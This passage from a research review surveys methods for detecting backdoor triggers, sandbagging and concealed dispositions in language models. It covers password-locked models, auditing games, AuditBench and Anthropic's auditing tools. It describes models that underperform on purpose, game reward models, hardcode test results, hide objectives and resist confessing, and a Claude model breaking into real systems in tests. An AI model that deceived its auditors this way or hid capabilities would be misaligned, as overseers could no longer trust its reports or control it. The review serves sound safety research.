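In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. They used activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. They listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing text already in French or German. Across three model sizes, the two lists shared between three and six heads (a Jaccard index, or shared heads divided by distinct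 heads, of 0.18 to 0.43), where chance would give almost none. The researchers conclude that the trigger takes over the components the model ordinarily uses for language.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in early layers gather information from the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. In later layers, the activations at that position carry the trigger's signal, since replacing them removes its effect, but a probe that recognizes French text classifies them as English. The final layer converts the signal into French words. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a separate subspace, a set of directions that the model doesn't normally use to represent French.

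The evidence for a separate subspace is limited. The researchers couldn't find a stable direction for ordinary French in most of the layers where the signal is hidden, so it isn't clear what the signal would be separate from. They rely mainly on the patching results, which show that the signal is present but not which direction it lies in.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. The probe misses the signal mainly in layers 17 to 26, while the shared heads that stand out most for French in the same model are in layers 27 and 30. The trigger's signal could stay separate from ordinary language processing through most of the layers and merge with it near the end. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the final layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike.

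If a trigger uses the model's ordinary machinery for a behaviour, an activation-space search can produce the behaviour by acting on that machinery, without reproducing the trigger. But the same vector would probably also work in a clean model, so it wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor. If the trigger's signal has its own subspace, a search that steers towards ordinary French, or uses a French probe as its score, could miss it. An untargeted search such as MELBO would have a better chance of finding it because it rewards any large change in later activations. A vector in that subspace might also have no effect in a clean model, which would make it much better evidence of a backdoor.

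The vector does not contain the trigger's words in either case. To recover the words, the auditor would still need to search for a prompt that reproduces the activations.

The same study suggests that word order makes that search only a little harder. Five of the six orders of the three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries usually destroyed the effect, so the search would still need to find the right words.

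Some probes do detect backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which linear probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than an untriggered one. Some were trained on generic pairs of examples with no information about the trigger. The probes can't find a trigger by themselves, because they need a triggered prompt to detect. But a probe trained on generic pairs might replace the labelled probe in Graham and colleagues' experiment, which would remove the need to know the trigger in advance. None of these studies tried this.

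### Triggers in memorized training data

A model may also have memorized the examples that planted the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), makes the model reproduce training text and looks for recurring pieces. It then tests each piece as a possible trigger, checking for unusual patterns in attention and in the output probabilities. The method requires no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour, and it runs the model without retraining it. A long random password is also no harder to find than a short one if the model repeats it.

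The scanner recovered working triggers for several kinds of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner succeeded on most of the six models that write insecure code. The paper adds that it may miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers in models that an attacker has trained not to respond to similar inputs.

The method fails if the model hasn't memorized the examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of memorization. This may be because their triggers were topics and attitudes expressed in many ways, which left no fixed phrase to memorize. They also report that activation matching can strengthen the evidence, which suggests using the two methods together.

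## Tests on models trained to withhold a capability

A sandbagging model may have a trigger that restores its full performance, but an auditor can detect the sandbagging without finding the trigger. Any prompt, change to the activations or extra training that raises the score without supplying the answers shows that the model was holding back. To compare these methods, researchers need models whose true ability they know.

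### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models of this kind. They took a strong model and a much weaker one and collected answers from both to questions from the same source. Then they trained the strong model on two sets of examples:

question → weak model's answer

password + question + password → strong model's answer

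The resulting model answers like the weak model unless the prompt contains the password. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated the poor programs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

The password shows that the model still has the ability, because the password contains no information about the task. If a model solves 60% of programming problems with the password and 5% without it, an arbitrary string can't have taught it to solve the additional problems. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they don't count a prompt as reasonable if it supplies the capability. For example, a French–English dictionary in the prompt would invalidate a test of whether the model can translate French words.

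Researchers can also treat the score with the password as a ceiling and calculate what share of the hidden performance a method recovers. Deep causal transcoding, for example, recovered 32% on a locked mathematics model.

### Unlocking with demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock their models by fine-tuning them on correct answers, without using the password. This is also a search by gradient descent, but over the model's weights. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a worked solution, training repeatedly on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that these questions need more because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorize.

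Training on demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject outside the locked set was much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. An auditor using such demonstrations would underestimate the hidden ability.

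Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce. Investigator models have the same difficulty with very rare behaviours.

### Circuit-broken models

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering hidden capabilities. To make a harder test, they further trained a password-locked model with circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activations when the password is absent. The test is harder because circuit breaking disrupts the processing that leads to an answer, while an ordinary password lock may change little besides the answer itself.

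*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning was generally the most effective method in *The Elicitation Game*. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) notes that activation steering largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested several methods on the same two kinds of organism, built from a base and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral. The table gives the accuracy after each intervention:

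| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the reply for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
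| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, simple prompting did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which reverses the usual ranking. The most likely reason is a shortage of fine-tuning data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case.

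The comparison doesn't include the untouched models, so it ranks the methods without showing how much each one gained. Some of the scores may not reflect any recovered knowledge. The two prompting methods scored about 25% on the circuit-broken instruct model, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions.

For the last method in the table, Niyigaba and colleagues measured which attention heads' activations vary together across questions, then looked for the heads that lose the most connections to their own group when the model sandbags. They first tried this on models that were instructed, rather than trained, to answer wrongly. Switching off the selected heads raised the MMLU score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads gave a score of 22%.

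In the models trained to withhold a capability, switching off the selected heads added at most 1.4 points to what prompting achieved. The larger gains in the table came from training those heads on correct answers. A change to the activations that cancels an instruction to withhold a capability may therefore have little effect when the withholding is trained into the weights.

### When steering works

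Tan and colleagues had much more success with steering, but they used information that an auditor wouldn't have. They locked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in four ways: by instruction, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. For each model and layer, they calculated a direction v, the difference between the average activations in the honest and locked conditions, scaled to length one. They then replaced each activation vector h with

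h + (t − h·v)·v

where t is the average honest value along v. Suppose v is (1, 0), t is 3 and the locked activation is (−4, 7). The edit changes the activation to (3, 7), so the first number takes its honest value and the second stays the same. Ordinary steering would add a fixed amount to the first number whatever its current value.

For the first three kinds of lock, editing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On the circuit-broken models, the median was 2%, and editing did not work at any layer.

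Tan and colleagues explain this by the order in which the layers act. In an ordinary lock, early layers write a signal to underperform along v, and a later layer reads it to produce the answer. An edit has to come between these two steps. If it comes too early, later layers write the signal again, and if it comes too late, the signal has already led to the wrong answer. In a circuit-broken model, many layers rewrite the whole activation vector, so correcting one direction at any single point is not enough.

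The experiment shows that a simple unlocking edit exists for most ordinary locks, but it doesn't show that a search could find it. The researchers needed the password to calculate v for the fine-tuned locks, and an untargeted search would have to find a similar direction without the password.

A second edit unlocked even the circuit-broken models. The researchers ran each model on the password, stored what its attention layers read from those tokens, and inserted the stored values into runs without the password. Full recovery was guaranteed because the edit repeats the computation the model performs when the password is in its prompt.

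More surprisingly, the wrong password worked about as well, as did an unrelated rare string in the same format. Without the characters that marked the beginning and end of the password, recovery fell to between 60% and 70%. The edit is equivalent to including the text in the prompt, so typing a wrong password in the right format should also have unlocked these models. A prompt search would therefore have many strings to find, not just the one the researchers planted.

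### The UK auditing game

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the model was locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran the study with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

A red team prepared five models. Two imitated a weaker model on some or all tests unless a password was present, and the other three were benign. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to mislead the auditors. A blue team, who didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models and then 80 more with training allowed. They could compare each model with a small model they knew to be honest.

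The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A model counted as correctly classified if the estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | What it was | Probability without training | Probability with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
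| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the trusted small model | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, they classified two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple, but now got Oak wrong.

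Most of the early mistakes came from prompting. The blue team tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusually large improvements. But benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and the models responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew and the trusted model did.

Reading transcripts didn't help much either, because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The blue team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected the models under test to be more capable than the trusted one, so ordinary failures looked deliberate.

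Linear probes for deception correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was much more effective. For each test, the blue team chose a transcript of Claude solving a task that the model had struggled with, and trained the model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had been withholding most. One demonstration per test fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, though Oak's was restored only after the game. During the game, the blue team ran out of time before training Oak on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not change its performance on those challenges, so their final score understates what the method can do.

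It would still have produced false alarms. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, and the blue team still suspected Baobab. The game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Random noise

Tice and colleagues (2024) proposed a search that needs no demonstrations and no gradient. It adds random noise to the weights:

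θ′ = θ + ε, with each entry of ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

Adding noise to the weights also disturbs the activations in every layer, so this method is close to an activation-space search that tries random directions. Sandbagging may depend on a more fragile mechanism than the ability it hides. If so, moderate noise would disrupt the sandbagging first and raise the score, while more noise would also damage the ability. In a model that isn't sandbagging, noise should mostly lower the score.

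The usual measure is the improvement ratio:

ξ = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

A model that scores 40% normally and 50% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.25.

After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method, which they call fuzzing, on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. Taylor and colleagues had seen ratios of about 2 in models merely instructed to sandbag.

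The ratio can exceed 1 even if the noise does nothing, because it uses the best of several measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and an auditor measures it ten times on different sets of 100 questions. The best result will average about 58%, which gives a ratio of nearly 1.2. Auditors can avoid this bias by choosing the noise level on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another.

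Niyigaba and colleagues chose the noise level on separate questions and still found large differences between models. Among models instructed to sandbag, noise raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 56% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 47% to 46%. In models trained to sandbag, accuracy with noise remained below chance. Noise is therefore a low-compute first test, but a negative result is weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, especially if it may have been trained to do so.

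### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning is a useful comparison for the other methods because it can change far more of the model than a prompt or a single vector can. If a model improves greatly after training on one demonstration but not under prompting or steering, those searches have probably missed something. However, fine-tuning can also more easily teach the model something new.

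In the auditing game, the password raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35. The password result suggests that Oak had been withholding fewer than 35 points, so the demonstration may also have taught it better ways to use its tools.

In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. Training brought most of the models close to 100%, whether or not they had been sandbagging. A large improvement on new science problems is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because a single solved problem doesn't contain the answers to others. Even then, the model may only have learned to follow the required format or to reason for longer.

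An auditor can estimate the effect of teaching by giving a trusted model the same training. In the auditing game, one demonstration raised the trusted model's score on a set of reasoning puzzles by 10 points, so a similar gain in a suspect model would be weak evidence of sandbagging. This estimate is rough because models differ in how much they have left to learn.

Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on the test task before measuring dangerous capabilities, without first checking whether the models are sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs its highest score, and the reason for the earlier low score matters less. The reason does matter to a developer deciding whether to trust the model with other work.

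### When good demonstrations are unavailable

For tasks that people can't do well, the auditor may have only poor demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether a weaker model could supervise the training. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers recovered nearly all of the hidden performance if the supervisor was moderately weaker. If it was much weaker, the researchers had to follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

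Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's grading mistakes. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, even when the supervisor was a small Llama model. Fine-tuning got the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

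Jang and colleagues also found that models could learn to resist reinforcement learning, but that fine-tuning on good demonstrations quickly restored their performance. In both studies, researchers had trained the models to underperform.

A model that withheld an ability by its own reasoning might be harder to unlock than these models, which were trained to withhold it. A password lock can be a simple rule added to a model whose earlier training has already made the ability easy to bring out. In an experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to remove as locks added afterwards. A model with its own reasons to sandbag might also adapt to the attempt to unlock it. In the weak-supervision experiments, models that could tell training from deployment performed well during training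 and then went back to sandbagging.

Such a model might be easier to catch in one respect, because it would have to work out when to underperform and by how much, and it might do so in written reasoning that a monitor could read. Cedar didn't need to reason about this because it had been trained directly to underperform.

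## Tests on models trained to conceal a disposition

An auditor looking for a trigger often knows what the triggered model will do, and one who suspects sandbagging can watch for a rising score. But an auditor looking for a concealed disposition does not know whether the model flatters its users, favours a country or cheats at programming, and so has no target string to optimize and no rubric to give a judge. Asking the model rarely helps, because the researchers have trained it not to admit to the disposition.

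### An auditing game and the agents that replayed it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that grade a language model's replies during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore had a language model play the game, with the ability to chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. This auditing agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. With a 13% chance per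 run, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43% of the time, so the improvement may come from repeated attempts rather than better investigations. Both figures may also be too high, because Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each test model and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person then had to identify these behaviours among many suspicious-looking transcripts.

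Models that don't hide their behaviour are easier to audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, audited models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models.

### How AuditBench hides its dispositions

*AuditBench*, from February 2026, covers 14 dispositions with 56 models, whereas a single game tests only one objective. The main versions are copies of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is writing training data.

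For each disposition, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the disposition and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

An automated attacker then provoked confessions, and another language model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. The milder of two methods for training models not to confess taught them to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), also penalized the original confessions and suppressed them more effectively. Models trained on documents still confessed more readily than models trained on conversations.

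The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to submit its ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and twelve that each added a tool. They ran each configuration 16 times per model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

### Many prompts at once

Three of the tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling supplies the first words of the reply, and the model continues from there. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. The agent could use each tool one input at a time or through a second language model that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs per call.

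| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the disposition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tools, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion in bulk | 58.0% |
| User sampling in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in bulk | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an auditing agent that ran preset scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The same three tools made no difference when the agent used them on one input at a time, but added 16 to 22 points when it used them in bulk. In one case, when the agent sampled user messages in bulk, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent with only chat rarely found it.

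Some of the advantage must come from reading more replies. The 25,000-token limit did not count tool output, so an agent with a bulk tool saw far more text under the same limit. No configuration sent ordinary chat prompts in bulk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of many varied prompts from that of an unusual format.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms. A run counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong, and *AuditBench* includes no clean models, for which an agent should report nothing.

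### When access to the internals helps

Five of the tools were white-box. Two added steering vectors, and one listed the active latents of a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens translated a middle layer's activations into words. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to interpret activations, described those activations in sentences.

These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on the KTO models.

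Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques revealed the content of the documents that some models were trained on. This probably worked because such a model is trained on thousands of descriptions of PRISM-4, which makes words about the disposition easy to detect even when the prompt concerns something else. A model trained on conversations learns to produce the behaviour without being trained on descriptions of it.

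Prompting usually did better than white-box tools, even where those tools helped. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with autoencoder latents about governance and regulation, 14 with activation oracles, 15 with bulk prefilling, and 15 with bulk text completion.

The success of text completion also depended heavily on the training method. When run in bulk, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. Completing raw text makes a document-trained model produce more text like its training documents, so the tool may mostly have been recovering training data, as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does. On conversation-trained models with KTO, no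 tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Evidence the agent did not use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they traced it partly to agents not using their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for completing text one input at a time, the agent never called it. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would have written anyway.

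Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the model about a third as many messages of their own as agents without them. They identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering misled agents even more, because it made models admit to misconduct that nobody had planted, and agents spent their time on these false confessions.

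Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but agents called it sycophancy.

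The agent caused some of these failures, and a more capable one might use the same tools better. The rankings therefore apply to the tools as used by Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models now available.

### Better ways to make a model confess

The poor result for honesty steering partly reflects a crude vector. Sheshadri and colleagues computed it from the difference between one honest and one deceptive reply. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and then either admitted or hid it. One of their two methods edits an activation h only if its component along the honesty direction v falls below a threshold m:

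h′ = h + (s − h·v)·v if h·v < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Here v has length one and s is a target value taken from honest replies. The edit resembles the one Tan and colleagues used on sandbagging models, but this one does not change tokens above the threshold.

The *AuditBench* agent found 83% to 91% of the dispositions in document-trained models with the new vector, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool. Herbster and colleagues changed both the vector and the way of applying it, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. They also report results only for document-trained models, where bulk text completion also exceeds 80%.

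In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the optimization before the audit. They planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model and ask the model what is unusual about itself. The approach needs no target for the new model, but it works only on models derived from the same original.

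On *AuditBench*, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, but that comparison used the benchmark's earlier figures. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that 11.2% of the KTO training pairs used a user's message, instead of the assistant's reply, as the text to imitate. After they retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments, bulk text completion scored 58.0%, so the adapter's lead is uncertain.

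Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a replica of the model from the Marks game. The replica had 52 habits that exploited flaws in reward models. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but it never stated the objective that connected them, so an auditor would have had to infer it.

### The effect of how researchers plant a behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how far such results depend on the way a behaviour got into the model. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in two small models. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. Six of the methods trained the model on documents, on conversations or with DPO, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh built the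 quirk into the data for one model's original DPO stage, which is closer to how an accidental disposition might arise.

A quirk that shows more often is easier to find, whatever the training method. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk displayed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 points of the model from the seventh method. *AuditBench* does not match rates in this way, so part of the difference between its groups may come from the strength of the behaviour.

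Large differences remained after the matching. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk from an activation oracle's descriptions, on prompts unrelated to it:

| How the model got the quirk | Average success |
|---|---|
| All seven methods together | 41.1% |
| Worked into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Imitating the replies of another model with the quirk | 16.3% |
| The same, where the other model had learned by DPO | 5.6% |

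The last two rows cover 96 student models that learned from a teacher built on a different base model. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it may not pick up that style.

No single rule predicted which models' quirks would be easy to find. The ranking of the training methods by difficulty changed with the quirk, the interpretability technique and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which should have made quirks harder to find, did so in two of eight comparisons, made them easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Three orderings of the training data gave similar results, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

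The experiment covered models with only about a billion parameters, and its main tests were white-box, but *AuditBench* shows a similar dependence for prompting. Bulk text completion would have scored about 79% if nine tenths of its models had learned from documents, and about 37% if only one tenth had. A success rate on planted models therefore depends partly on the mix of models the researchers chose to build. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every technique on model organisms made in several ways, including students of DPO-trained models, and reporting how strongly each model shows its behaviour.

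### Sampling and optimization without a target

Varied prompts work well when a disposition affects many situations. A batch of 100 prompts will probably catch one that shows in 3% of replies, but will almost certainly miss one that shows in 1 reply in 10,000. An auditor who knew the disposition could use optimization to search for those rare replies, but in these tests the auditor doesn't know it, so the search has to optimize a more general score.

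One candidate is the difference between the suspect model and the model it came from. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, attached a "cartridge" to the original model, a small set of trained vectors that its attention layers read as if they came from earlier tokens. With the weights frozen, they trained the cartridge α to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary instructions:

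minimize over α the average over x of KL(p_suspect(· | x) ‖ p_α(· | x))

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and p_α is the original model with the cartridge. The disposition appears in neither the formula nor the instructions. The method relies on the cartridge being too small to copy every difference between the two models. If a hidden preference is the most consistent difference, the cartridge will learn it first and leave out the many small changes that normally mask it. Suppose the preference raises a score for Fanta by 1.0 on ordinary prompts and the other changes lower it by 0.8. The score rises by only 0.2 in the suspect model, but by 1.0 with a cartridge that captures only the preference.

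Talaei and colleagues planted a preference for owls in one copy of Llama 3.2 3B and a preference for Fanta in another. Two auditing agents then examined the models with no knowledge of the topic:

| Preference | Agent | Suspect model | Original model with cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | *AuditBench* agent | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | *AuditBench* agent | 17% | 67% |

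These tests favoured the method in some respects. Petri had instructions to look for preferences. The researchers had also planted each preference by training the model to imitate a copy of itself with a biased system prompt, and a cartridge acts on the model in much the same way as a prompt. The researchers attribute part of the method's success to this similarity. LoRA adapters with more parameters also learned the preference but didn't make it easier to detect reliably. Petri's success rate with these adapters was 10% for owls and 47% for Fanta.

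Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, used the same kind of difference in two methods that they tested on *AuditBench* itself. One keeps only the dominant direction of the change in each weight matrix. It greatly improved on earlier methods for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for conversation-trained ones. The other amplifies differences between the two models' next-token scores, so that the suspect model's replies include words it has become slightly more likely to use. It performed about as well, and it can work without the original model by using a reference model with a safety prompt.

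Once sampling has suggested a disposition, the auditor has a target and can test it. The method from Kane and colleagues trains the suspect model and a comparison model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but updates only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the disposition should learn from fewer parameters. They measure this by

R = score after training a share p of the parameters / score after training all of them

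This method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when p was between 10% and 20%. If p is too large, the original learns the behaviour too and the difference disappears. The examples only had to be related to the disposition. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for rapid deployment. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

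None of these studies tested vectors from an untargeted search such as MELBO on *AuditBench*. Both steering tools in the original benchmark used contrasts that a person had chosen, between honest and deceptive replies or between openings that invite a confession and neutral ones. The improved vector from Herbster and colleagues also used a contrast chosen by a person. The advantage of bulk sampling over steering therefore doesn't show that bulk sampling beats untargeted search.

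MELBO might miss a slight lean towards one country for the same reason that it missed the subtle arithmetic backdoor. It could also return hundreds of vectors, and an agent that overlooks a plain description in a Petri summary might overlook the one that matters. A fair test would compare both methods on models that had acquired their dispositions in several ways, with the same number of replies read for each method.

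## Audits of released models and models awaiting release

When nobody has planted a behaviour in a model, an auditor can check each discovery by rerunning the prompt but cannot count the behaviours the search missed.

Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, when it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts from tests in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found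 a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic could repeat that search because the transcripts already existed. Before a model's release, the conversations in which it will misbehave haven't happened yet, so auditors have to invent situations and see what it does.

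### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has released two tools, Petri and Bloom, in which language models invent and act out the test situations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Petri as a tool for exploring a model's conduct and Bloom as a tool for measuring a behaviour the auditor has already chosen.

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction that describes a situation. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model being tested and adapts to its replies. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, or prefill the tested model's reply. A person then reads the transcripts.

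Anthropic's pre-release audits work in much the same way. In one seed from the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the auditor stages a competition between content moderation models. The auditor gives the model under test real user data marked "Do Not Use" and checks whether the model trains on it anyway.

Another 31 seeds concerned subtle biases. In one audit, a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, and Claude replied that the figure was 25% to 40%. In another branch of the conversation, the user claimed 70%, and Claude replied that it was 5% to 25%. Together the replies suggest that Claude was arguing against whatever the user had said, though either one alone could pass for an ordinary correction.

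The seeds also limit the search. An auditor model with a seed about data misuse may try dozens of approaches without revealing whether the audited model favours one country. Petri's preset scenarios gave agents no overall advantage on *AuditBench*.

Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour and works in four stages:

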